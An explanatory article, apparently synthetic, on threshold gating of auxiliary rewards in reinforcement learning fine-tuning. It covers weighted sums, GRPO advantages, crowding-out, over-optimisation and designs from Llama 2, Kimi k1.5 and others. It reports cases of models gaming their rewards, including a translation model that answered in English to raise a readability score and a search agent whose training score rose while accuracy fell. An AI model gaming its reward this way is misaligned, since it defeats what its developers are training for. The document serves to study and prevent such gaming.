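# Threshold gating of secondary rewards in reinforcement learning fine-tuning

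## Fine-tuning a model on more than one reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning adjusts a language model that has already learned to continue text from a very large corpus. The model answers prompts, developers give each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often want more than one thing from an answer, such as a program that works and also runs fast, so they score each answer on several criteria and combine the scores. Threshold gating combines them when one criterion matters more than the rest. It reduces a secondary reward to its minimum unless the answer reaches a chosen standard on the main criterion. This is meant to stop an easily earned reward from rising at the expense of the main objective, which can happen when developers simply add the rewards together.

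### One training step

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, and the model samples several responses to each one. A response is one complete output, also called a rollout or a trajectory. Responses to the same prompt differ because a language model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, with some candidates more probable than others. A scoring procedure then assigns each response a number, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the tokens of high-scoring responses become more probable in that context and those of low-scoring responses less probable. The next step samples from the updated model.

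*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a large run of this kind. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and each step used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During the run, the developers scored the model's outputs but did not show it worked solutions or prescribe how to reach an answer. A preference that developers hold but do not score therefore has no effect on the update.

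### Where the scores come from

Some rewards come from an ordinary program that compares a final answer with the known solution, runs code against unit tests (small checks with a known correct result), times the code, or counts the tokens in the response. Other rewards come from a model. A reward model is a network trained on pairs of responses, each labeled with the one people preferred, to predict such preferences as a number. Developers can also give a general-purpose language model a list of criteria and ask it to judge responses.

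A single training run may use all of these. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing together. The main score in mathematics was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in code it was the share of unit tests passed. For writing, where no program can check quality, a judge model decided which rubric criteria the text met. All four tasks also had a length reward, which was full up to a reference length and fell to zero at twice that length.

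Reward models and programs err in different ways. DeepSeek-AI did not use reward models for mathematics and code because the team had seen models exploit them in large training runs. It did use them for general conversation, where it had no program to score responses, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because longer use risked the same problem. Programs are harder to fool about what they check, but they check little. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same credit as a sound derivation. Timers and length counters check even less. A timer measures well how fast code runs, but not whether the code does its job.

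### The weighted sum

Write *q* for the primary reward, the score for what the designer mainly wants, such as correctness or judged quality. Write *s* for an auxiliary reward, a secondary score that the designer wants only if quality holds. The simplest way to train on both is to add them:

$$R = q + w \cdot s$$

The weight *w* sets how much speed counts relative to quality. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and *w* is 0.5, a speed score of 1 adds as much to the total as a quality score of 0.5. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers with several rewards usually add them up and give the total to an algorithm that people had mostly used with a single reward.

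DeepSeek-AI also combined rewards. For reasoning tasks, it gave equal weight to accuracy and format, where the format score checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the prescribed tags. Because the model tended to mix English and Chinese, the team later added a third term, the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This term reduced performance a little, which the team accepted for the sake of readability. An auxiliary reward can therefore reduce performance on the main objective even when it measures exactly what it should.

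The sum cannot express the condition "only if quality holds". Under *R*, a large enough gain in *s* can offset a loss in *q*, and the training algorithm receives only the total.

### From rewards to advantages

A raw reward is a poor guide for an update because the same score, such as 0.8, can be good on a hard prompt and bad on an easy one. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some comparison level. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

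An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its comparison level from a second network, typically about as large as the model in training, which learns to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It drops the second network and compares the responses to one prompt with each other. Those responses form a group. For a group of *G* responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

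$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

When the scorer grades only the finished output, every token in the response receives this same value.

Suppose a coding prompt has four responses and *w* is 0.5. For each response, *q* is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and *s* is 1 if it runs fast and 0 if it runs slowly.

| Response | *q* | *s* | *R* | *R* minus mean | Advantage |
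|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes, fast | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| passes, slow | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fails, fast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| fails, slow | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.75 | −1.16 |

The mean is 0.75. The squared differences from it add up to 1.25, and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of responses) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.65. Some implementations divide by 4 instead, which makes every advantage in the table about 15% larger but doesn't change the signs or the order. The calculations in *GDPO* and *CONCUR* divide by one less than the number of responses.

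With these numbers, the update correctly makes both working programs more likely and both broken ones less likely. But it pushes the fast broken program down only a third as hard as the slow broken one, purely because of its speed. At *w* = 1, the slow working program and the fast broken one both have an advantage of zero, and at higher weights the broken one has the higher advantage. A small weight keeps the order right in this group, but in a group where every program fails, speed alone still determines the ranking.

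Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so only their relative spacing within the group matters. Liu and colleagues work through a case with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. One response earns neither reward, and the other earns one or both. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 either way, so a response that earns both rewards is reinforced no more strongly than a response that earns only one.

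Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies rare outcomes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that prompts the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong have a small standard deviation and hence larger advantages. With correctness as the only reward and eight responses, a single correct response has an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.94 for each correct response in an evenly split group. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing through this term. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, to avoid dividing by zero.

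### The penalty for drifting

Most training objectives also subtract a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This KL penalty discourages the model from producing unusual text that the scorer may judge unreliably. The coefficient that sets the penalty's strength is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*.

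### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for. For example, a model's responses may grow longer and more confident in tone because the reward model scores such responses highly, whether or not they are more accurate. In the formal definition that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates, a true reward and its stand-in are hackable if the stand-in ranks one policy (a way for the model to behave) strictly above another and the true reward ranks it strictly below. Almost any stand-in that doesn't rank all policies as the true reward does is hackable by this definition, so the practical concern is how far training can go before the disagreement does damage.

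Past that point, over-optimisation sets in, meaning that training continues to improve the stand-in measure while the real objective declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they used its labels to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as stand-ins. They then optimised a language model against a stand-in and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

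The gold score first rose and then fell while the stand-in's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller β, which came with a larger reward model, moves the peak further out. More training data for the stand-in also helped. A larger language model did not over-optimise noticeably more than a small one.

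Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial model. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run sooner would have done. They warned that this result could depend on their training settings, so it is a reason not to rely on the penalty alone, but it does not show that the penalty is useless.

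Since then, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) has fitted the same curve to methods that train no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) selected and reweighted a fixed model's responses instead of training a model. They found that the best attainable gain grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the stand-in.

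### When the scores are right and the sum is wrong

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, training went wrong because the scorer gave high marks to responses that did not deserve them. Training on two rewards can go wrong even when both are scored accurately, as they are for the third program in the table above, which is fast but fails its tests. If training drifts towards programs like it, the auxiliary reward rises while the primary objective stalls or falls, which is called crowding-out. The imperfect stand-in here is the sum *R*, because the designer wanted speed in working programs and *R* also rewards speed in broken ones.

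With a gate, a program receives its speed reward only if it passes its tests. Of the four responses above, the third would lose its 0.5, and both broken programs would score zero. Leng and colleagues describe gating as a common design and cite half a dozen earlier works that use it.

*How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) applies the rule to almost exactly this case, a small language model that learns to write optimisation scripts for graphics processors. A script can earn partial credit for getting part of the way through the test pipeline, but the speed bonus requires numerically correct output and a sufficiently large measured improvement. The design also rounds timing gains into steps, so that small fluctuations in measured time do not always change the reward. In addition to the gate, it limits the weight of the speed bonus, which keeps ordinary correct scripts ranked above incorrect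 ones.

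## How an easy secondary reward crowds out the main one

Under a weighted sum, an easy secondary reward starts to crowd out the main one because it distinguishes between responses more often. If a model writes eight programs for one coding prompt, their running times will nearly always differ, so the speed reward ranks them in almost every group, while the correctness reward does so only when some pass and some fail. With a pass rate of one in eight, about a third of the groups of eight contain no correct program ((7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34), and in those groups speed alone determines the advantages.

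Speed is also easier to change. The model already skips a check or stops early in some samples, so training only has to make this more common. Writing correct programs more often may require a long chain of steps that the model rarely completes. Early updates therefore improve speed more than correctness.

Correctness suffers because all responses share the same parameters. When training makes a hasty answer more probable on one prompt, hasty answers usually become more probable on other prompts too, including those the model used to solve by working slowly. Training can only reinforce what the model samples, so as the model samples fewer careful attempts, the behaviour that produced correct answers gets less reinforcement. If the pass rate falls from 1/8 to 1/16, the share of groups of eight without a correct response rises from 34% to 60%, and even more of the updates depend on speed.

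*COPO* (2025) describes a similar pattern with a format reward. The model soon learns the prescribed format, but its reasoning stays poor. Once every response in a group has the right format and a wrong answer, every advantage is zero.

### Eight responses under a sum

Suppose one of eight responses is correct and slow, three are wrong and fast, and four are wrong and slow. The reward is *R* = *q* + *s*, and the mean reward is 0.625.

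| Kind of response | Number | *q* | *s* | *R* | *R* minus mean | Total for the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, slow | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.575 | +0.575 |
| wrong, fast | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.375 | +1.125 |
| wrong, slow | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.425 | −1.700 |

Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.46, gives advantages of 1.25, 0.82 and −0.93.

The correct response gets the largest single push, but the three fast wrong ones together get almost twice as much. This alone would not make accuracy fall. If training could adjust the probability of each kind of response separately, the correct kind would grow fastest and eventually become the most common, because it has the highest reward. But the five slow responses share some feature, perhaps longer reasoning or a test before the final answer, and their pushes add up to 0.575 − 1.7 = −1.125. An update that acts on this shared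 feature will make it rarer. Without the speed reward, correctness would be the only reward, the same five pushes would add up to +0.375, and training would favour slow work.

### Why no single weight removes the problem

A smaller weight on speed looks like the obvious remedy. With *R* = *q* + *w* · *s*, let *p* be the share of correct responses in the group and *s̄* the mean speed score. The mean reward is *p* + *w* · *s̄*, and a wrong response with full speed has a reward of *w*. It therefore stays at or below the mean only if

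$$w \le \frac{p}{1 - \bar{s}}$$

In the example, *p* is 0.125 and *s̄* is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25. At that weight the fast wrong responses have zero advantage, and at lower weights their advantage is negative. The total advantage of the slow responses changes sign at the same weight.

The limit depends on the pass rate. With *s̄* still at 0.5, the limit is 1 when half the responses are correct, 0.25 when one in eight is, and about 0.03 when one in 64 is. Prompts in a training batch vary widely in difficulty, and the pass rate on each prompt changes as the model learns. A weight that is safe on the hardest prompts makes speed almost irrelevant on prompts the model solves half the time.

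If no response in a group is correct, the limit is zero, and even a tiny weight has its full effect. In a group of three fast and five slow responses, all wrong, the advantages are about 1.21 and −0.72 whether *w* is 1 or 0.01. Liu and colleagues swept over reward weights to test how much tuning the weight helps in practice.

### The reward that varies more has more influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a general expression for the influence of each reward in a sum. For very large groups, the correlation between reward *i* and the GRPO advantage is

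$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward *i*, σ is that of the total, and *Xᵢ* is the sum of the covariances of reward *i* with the other rewards. If the rewards are unrelated, *Xᵢ* is zero and the correlation is just σᵢ/σ, so the reward that varies more has more influence. Applied to the eight responses, the formula gives 0.51 for correctness and 0.68 for speed. A pass-or-fail score with pass rate *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.33 at one in eight but only 0.12 at one in 64. Correctness thus has least influence on the prompts where the model most needs to learn it.

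Ichihara and colleagues then trained three small models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards. BLEURT is a learned score for translation accuracy, and jReadability measures how easy the Japanese is to read. In the training run whose curves they plot, the readability score consistently varied more than the accuracy score. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, so a 50% win rate means no preference.

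| Model | BLEURT before and after GRPO | jReadability before and after GRPO | Judge's preference for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.70 → 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Qwen | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Llama | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.90 | 35.6% |

Readability rose and accuracy fell in all three models. In one example, the Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words by returning a simpler sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The judge's verdicts varied by model. It preferred the trained Sarashina model by a clear margin, so a drop in the main score doesn't always mean that the output is worse overall. When Ichihara and colleagues standardised each reward separately before adding them, BLEURT no longer fell below its starting value in any model. But that method gives the rewards equal influence, which doesn't suit a designer who wants to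 reward speed only in correct programs.

### Interference under seven ways of combining rewards

A plain sum is only one way to combine several rewards into a single training signal. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested whether better-designed combinations avoid the problem. They trained three small models (two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and one of Qwen3-1.7B) on Math500, a set of math problems. The objectives were accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules scored each objective 0 or 1, and all three began with equal weight.

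Besides the fixed weighted sum, Lu and Jiang tried six established methods. Some adjust the weights during training, one concentrates on whichever objective is furthest behind, one treats conciseness and clarity as constraints with target values, and some use a separate gradient for each objective (the direction in which a small change to the parameters would improve it fastest). On the two Qwen2.5 models, every method improved some objectives while neglecting or worsening others, which Lu and Jiang call cross-objective interference. One of these models quickly lost accuracy as it gained conciseness and clarity under the fixed sum and a dynamic weighting scheme. On the other, the constraint method kept accuracy high but neglected conciseness and clarity. Qwen3-1.7B showed little of this interference under the same procedures, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the rewards.

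The equal weights explain part of this. The two easy rewards together outweigh the one for correctness, so a wrong answer that is short and clear gets a total reward of 2/3, while a correct answer that is long and unclear gets 1/3.

Lu and Jiang's own explanation uses covariance, which is positive when responses with a higher total also tend to have a higher score on the objective in question, and negative when they tend to have a lower one. For a small training step of size η, they show that

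$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, S)$$

where *rₘ* is the average score on objective *m*, *S* is the combined score, and the covariance is an average over prompts. For a weighted sum, Cov(*rₘ*, *S*) is the weighted sum of the covariances of *rₘ* with each reward, its own variance included. If correct answers tend to be long, the covariance between accuracy and conciseness is negative, and enough weight on conciseness makes the whole sum negative. The covariance also depends on what the model currently samples, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later under unchanged weights.

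For the eight responses above, the covariance of correctness with *R* is 0.072, compared with 0.109 without the speed reward. Adding the speed reward therefore removes about a third of the expected gain in accuracy, and it would need a weight above 2.9 to reverse the gain. The formula assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted separately. The real loss can be larger because responses share parameters. Lu and Jiang extend the result to GRPO-style updates of a neural network under further conditions.

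One of their measurements fits this explanation poorly. They compared the gradients of the three objectives and found that most pairs were nearly orthogonal and almost none pointed in opposing directions. They take this as evidence that the objectives interfere without their gradients conflicting. Yet if no other gradient opposes the one for accuracy, a small enough step along the weighted sum of the gradients cannot lower accuracy. Covariance alone does not account for the difference, but noisy estimates, larger steps or the optimiser's rescaling of the gradient could.

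To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang analyse how fast training approaches the highest attainable total reward. Progress can stall when the model gives the best response little probability, or when that response scores only slightly better than the alternatives. Both conditions hold in the example, where one response in eight is correct and earns a total of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for a fast wrong response. The analysis assumes that each prompt has a single best response, which is rarely true of text, so its explanation is plausible but has not been confirmed by measurement.

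Their remedy, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), estimates the covariance between each objective's reward and how strongly the update pushes each response. It does this at every training step and smooths the estimates over recent steps. If an objective's smoothed estimate is below its target, CTWA raises that objective's weight in proportion to the gap. The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other two objectives, and the weight on accuracy grew much faster than their weights.

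In the main experiments, CTWA gave the most balanced results. On Qwen3 it kept the highest accuracy while remaining competitive on the other objectives. On the Qwen2.5 models, the constraint method was sometimes slightly more accurate but did worse on conciseness and clarity. When Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with GRPO, three of the older methods kept higher accuracy than CTWA on these two models, but again did worse on other objectives. Lu and Jiang also set the priority by hand, by giving accuracy a higher target. If a batch contains no correct response, accuracy has no covariance with anything. CTWA then raises the weight on accuracy, but this has no effect until a correct response appears, because every accuracy reward in the batch is zero.

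### A search agent with a five-part reward

Crowding-out can also develop over a long run while the training score looks healthy. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes such a run with a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions with the help of a search tool. Correctness alone had not taught the model to search well, so Verma added rewards for behaviour. The total was a weighted sum of five terms:

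- correctness, measured as the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer
- grounding, a reward for answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages
- a penalty for the number of tool calls
- a penalty for queries that resemble earlier ones
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

All five reward terms counted whether or not the answer was right. At step 500, the training score was rising and the model answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right, averaged over several datasets. By step 1,000, the score had reached about 0.50, but held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the model made about one search per question.

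Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged around step 1,302, but the timeline in the same chapter shows the divergence by step 1,000. The timeline lists a collapse at step 1,302, when responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. Verma suspected that the limit was the cause and doubled it, but the collapse recurred at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was at fault, and later multiplied the four behaviour terms by a function of correctness.

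The model searched only once per question, which may explain how it gained reward while losing accuracy. One search keeps the penalties for tool calls and repeated queries low, and an answer copied from whatever it returns counts as grounded. But some questions need two or three successive searches, and a model that has learned to stop after one will miss many of them. In an earlier experiment on the same agent, Verma raised accuracy on such questions by about 15 percentage points by allowing up to four turns. This explanation is inferred from the numbers and differs from Verma's own description of an agent that learned to search a lot.

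This is one practitioner's account of one project. Verma reports that a later run with an ungated sum did not collapse, although it did worse than the gated version, so the sum alone does not explain the final collapse. The size of the earlier fall in accuracy is also uncertain. The project at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, where chance alone can move a score by about 16 points in either direction, though averaging over datasets narrows that range. Verma estimates that confirming even a five-point difference between two training set-ups takes about 16 runs of each. The run that collapsed is good evidence that accuracy can decline while the training score looks healthy, but weaker evidence about how often a summed reward causes such a decline.

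### The economic precedent

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in employment contracts, where an employer wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. If the employer pays by the piece and can't easily measure quality, the worker may produce more pieces of lower quality. The paper applies the same analysis to paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics expected to draw teachers' effort away from fostering curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression.

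In their model the worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, written together as *t*, at a personal cost *C*(*t*). The efforts produce expected measured results μ(*t*), and the contract pays a rate α for each kind of result. Apart from a fixed sum and an allowance for risk, the worker chooses *t* to maximise

$$\alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t)$$

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the cost depends only on total effort, so a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others. The employer should therefore pay less for a well-measured task when competing tasks are hard to measure, and in some cases should pay only a fixed wage. An employer can also encourage a task without paying for it, by lowering the reward for whatever competes with it.

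*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this lesson to the design of rewards for AI systems, warning that improving performance on what a reward measures may worsen performance on what it doesn't. Wang and Huang (2026) proved a formal version in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that a model divides limited effort among several aspects of quality and that its evaluators measure only some of them. The model then generally puts less effort into the unmeasured aspects than the designer would want, and never more. If effort is equally productive on every aspect, a measured aspect also gets too little effort when the evaluation gives it less weight than the designer does.

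The analogy with crowding-out is close, but the two cases differ in several ways. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer has trouble because quality is hard to measure. In the eight-response example, the tests measure correctness perfectly, but correctness loses influence because correct responses are rare. A worker also weighs pay against effort, whereas training changes a model's probabilities according to the responses it sampled. Wang and Huang acknowledge this difference and claim only that the model behaves as if it were dividing up a budget. Their theorem also concerns the point at which optimisation ends. In the example that point is harmless, since a correct and fast response would have the highest total reward, and the danger arises earlier in training. A fixed wage also has no useful counterpart, because a model learns nothing from a fixed reward, while a worker on a fixed wage may still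 do good work.

Two objectives also need not compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that multitask models allow for complements as well as substitutes. Tasks are substitutes when effort on one makes the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. A length reward gives the same credit for cutting repetition from a rambling proof, which may also make the proof more reliable, as for cutting the steps that catch errors, which makes it worse.

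## The hard gate and the argument for it

A hard gate makes the credit for brevity depend on the result. A shortened proof receives its length reward only if its quality score still reaches a threshold *t*, also called the quality bar. Below the threshold it receives $s_{\min}$, the lowest value that the auxiliary reward can take:

$$R = \begin{cases} q + w \cdot s & \text{if } q \ge t \\ q + w \cdot s_{\min} & \text{if } q < t \end{cases}$$

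When *q* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, passing means being correct. When *q* is graded, the designer must choose a value for *t*. In an experiment on code, Liu and colleagues used the share of tests passed as the primary reward and gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test, so their threshold was 1.

### What the gate guarantees

No failing response can outscore a passing one. Let response *a* pass and response *b* fail, so that $q_a \ge t > q_b$, and let *w* be zero or more. Since $s_a$ cannot be below $s_{\min}$,

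$$\begin{aligned} R_a &= q_a + w s_a \ge q_a + w s_{\min} \\ &> q_b + w s_{\min} = R_b \end{aligned}$$

This holds for every weight and every pair of speeds. Response *a* also leads by at least $q_a - q_b$, so the auxiliary reward can widen the gap between a pass and a fail but never narrow it.

The gate also stops speed from ranking the failing responses, because all of them receive the same $w s_{\min}$. In the example of eight responses from the previous section, this matters more than the ordering, because the correct response already had the highest total under the plain sum. With a gate, a weight of 1 and speed scored from 0 to 1, the same group looks like this:

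| Kind of response | Number | *q* | *s* | *R* | *R* minus mean | Total for the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, slow | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.05 | +1.05 |
| wrong, fast | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| wrong, slow | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.60 |

The pushes on the five slow responses now add up to +0.45, compared with −1.125 under the plain sum, so an update that acts on their shared feature makes careful work more common.

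Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.42, gives advantages of 2.47 and −0.35. Correctness alone would produce the same values, so speed has no influence on this group. Speed starts to matter when a group contains two passing responses of different speeds. If one of the three fast responses were also correct, the totals would be 2.0, 1.2 and six zeros, and the differences from the mean would be +1.6, +0.8 and −0.4. Training would then reinforce both correct responses, the fast one twice as strongly.

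The gate also removes the limit on the weight *w*. With pass-or-fail correctness, a wrong response always has the lowest possible total, so its advantage is never positive, whatever *w* is. If all eight responses are wrong, every advantage is zero.

The covariance that Lu and Jiang use to predict how fast an objective improves changes in the same direction. For pass-or-fail correctness with pass rate *p*, and speed scored from 0 upwards, the covariance of *q* with the gated reward is

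$$\mathrm{Cov}(q, R) = p(1-p)\,(1 + w\,\bar{s}_{\text{pass}})$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{pass}}$ is the mean speed of the correct responses. This is never less than *p*(1 − *p*), the value without a speed reward. In the example it is 0.131, compared with 0.109 for correctness alone and 0.072 for the plain sum.

The formula leaves out the effect of shared parameters. If short answers pass on easy prompts, the gated reward favours shorter answers there, and the model may start giving shorter answers to hard prompts too. The gate works against this only where some responses to the hard prompts are correct, so that the others can be compared with them.

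### Above the bar the plain sum returns

For responses that pass the threshold, the gated reward is quality plus *w* times speed. A response whose quality is lower by *d* still gets the higher reward if its speed advantage times *w* exceeds *d*. For example, with a threshold of 0.7 and *w* = 0.5, a response with quality 0.95 and speed 0.2 gets 1.05, while one with quality 0.72 and speed 0.9 gets 1.17. The second gets more because its extra speed adds 0.35, which exceeds the 0.23 it loses in quality.

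Speed can outweigh a quality difference of at most *w* times the full range of *s*, which is 0.5 here. Quality above the threshold spans only 0.3, so training could in principle move a model from excellent responses to barely acceptable ones. A designer can prevent this by lowering *w* until speed decides only between responses of nearly equal quality, or by raising *t* to the maximum, so that no differences in the primary reward remain among passing responses.

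The total also jumps at the threshold. A response with speed 0.9 has a total of 0.69 if its quality score is 0.69, and 1.15 if its quality score is 0.70. If a judge model assigns the quality score, an error of 0.01 can change the total by 0.46.

### Why the minimum and not zero

Many designs set the auxiliary reward to zero when a response fails. This works only if zero is the lowest value the auxiliary reward can take. For example, if the designer scores speed as a penalty from −1 to 0, every failing response receives the best possible speed score.

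In the eight-response example, the slow correct response would then have *s* = −0.8. At a weight of 1.5, its total is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while all seven wrong responses have a total of 0. The only correct response has an advantage of −2.47, so the update makes it less likely. If the wrong responses instead receive the minimum *s* of −1, each has a total of −1.5 and the correct response has an advantage of +2.47.

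With graded quality, a failing response can score higher than a passing one at modest weights if its speed penalty is set to zero. At *w* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.7, a response with quality 0.8 and a speed penalty of −0.6 has a total of 0.5. A failing response with quality 0.6 has a total of 0.6 if its penalty is zero, but 0.1 if its penalty is set to the minimum value of −1.

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a related risk with ungated penalties: a model penalized for each step may stop early to limit the penalty, without solving the problem. A gate that assigns failed attempts the minimum removes that incentive, since short and long failures are penalized equally. A gate that assigns them zero exempts all of them from the penalty, including the long ones.

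The simplest safeguard is to shift the auxiliary reward so that its lowest value is 0, and give failing responses 0. Adding the same constant to every response's reward does not change any advantage. An unbounded penalty has no minimum, so the designer has to cap it first. Liu and colleagues use 0 in their general gate formula, which suits their own length reward because it takes only the values 0 and 1.

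Designs that gate several terms together can hide the problem. In Verma's search agent, three of the four behaviour terms were penalties. Verma's later correctness gate multiplies the sum of all four by a factor that falls to zero when an answer shares no words with the reference. Such an answer receives neither the grounding reward nor the penalties. A fully correct answer would score below it only if the correct answer's penalties exceeded its grounding reward by about 1.37, so the flaw matters only if the penalties can grow that large.

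Giving a failing response a secondary reward between the minimum and its own score also weakens the guarantee. In Leng and colleagues' design, a response passes if its primary score *q* is at least one half, and a failing response receives the smaller of *s* and *q* as its secondary reward. When correctness is pass-or-fail, this is the same as the hard gate, because *q* is 0 for every failing response. When quality is graded and the secondary reward has a weight of 1, a failing response with *q* = 0.45 and *s* = 0.9 gets a total of 0.9, while a passing response with *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0 gets only 0.5.

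### Earlier designs and which of them are gates

*Llama 2* (2023) describes an early example of a threshold between two rewards. Meta trained its chat models with two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. If a prompt was tagged for potentially unsafe topics, or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

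This rule switches between two scores and, unlike a gate, does not guarantee that safe responses rank above unsafe ones. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.10 receives a reward of 0.10, while a safe but unhelpful response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives only 0.05. The later transformation of the scores preserves this order. Adding 0.15 to the helpfulness score of every response above the safety threshold would have ranked safe responses first on untagged prompts.

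*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report by the Kimi Team, gives a length reward that treats correct and wrong answers differently. The team introduced it because responses grew much longer during training. For each response in a group, they computed

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

which runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives λ and a wrong one receives the smaller of 0 and λ, so a wrong response can lose by being long but cannot gain by being short. The team then added this to the correctness reward with a weight. In early experiments the length reward slowed the first phase of training, so they began without it and switched it on later.

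Since zero is the middle of this scale, the rule is only half a gate. At any weight below 2, a correct response still outscores a wrong one, but length continues to rank the wrong responses. Suppose one response is correct and long, three are wrong and short, and four are wrong and long, with every response at one of the two extreme lengths and a weight of 1. The Kimi Team's algorithm subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the differences from the mean are the relevant quantities:

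| Rule for wrong responses | Correct, long | Each wrong, short | Each wrong, long | Total for the five long responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| receive λ (no gate) | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| receive the smaller of 0 and λ | +0.69 | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| receive −0.5 (hard gate) | +0.88 | −0.13 | −0.13 | +0.38 |

The Kimi Team's rule removes more than half of the pressure against long responses in this group, but short wrong answers still have a positive advantage. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticises the rule for encouraging all responses to be shorter and warns that it may intensify reward hacking. This criticism is slightly overstated, because a wrong response already below the midpoint gains nothing from becoming even shorter.

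Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, restricted the length reward to correct answers. Their reward is

$$R = q\,(1 - \alpha f)$$

where *q* is 1 or 0 and α is at least 0 and less than 1. The term *f* increases with length and stays between 0 and 1. To compute it, they compare a response's length with the mean and standard deviation among the correct responses to the same prompt, so that long solutions to hard problems do not suffer by comparison with short solutions to easy ones. At α = 0.2, a correct response one standard deviation shorter than average receives 0.95, one that is one standard deviation longer receives 0.85, and every wrong response receives 0.

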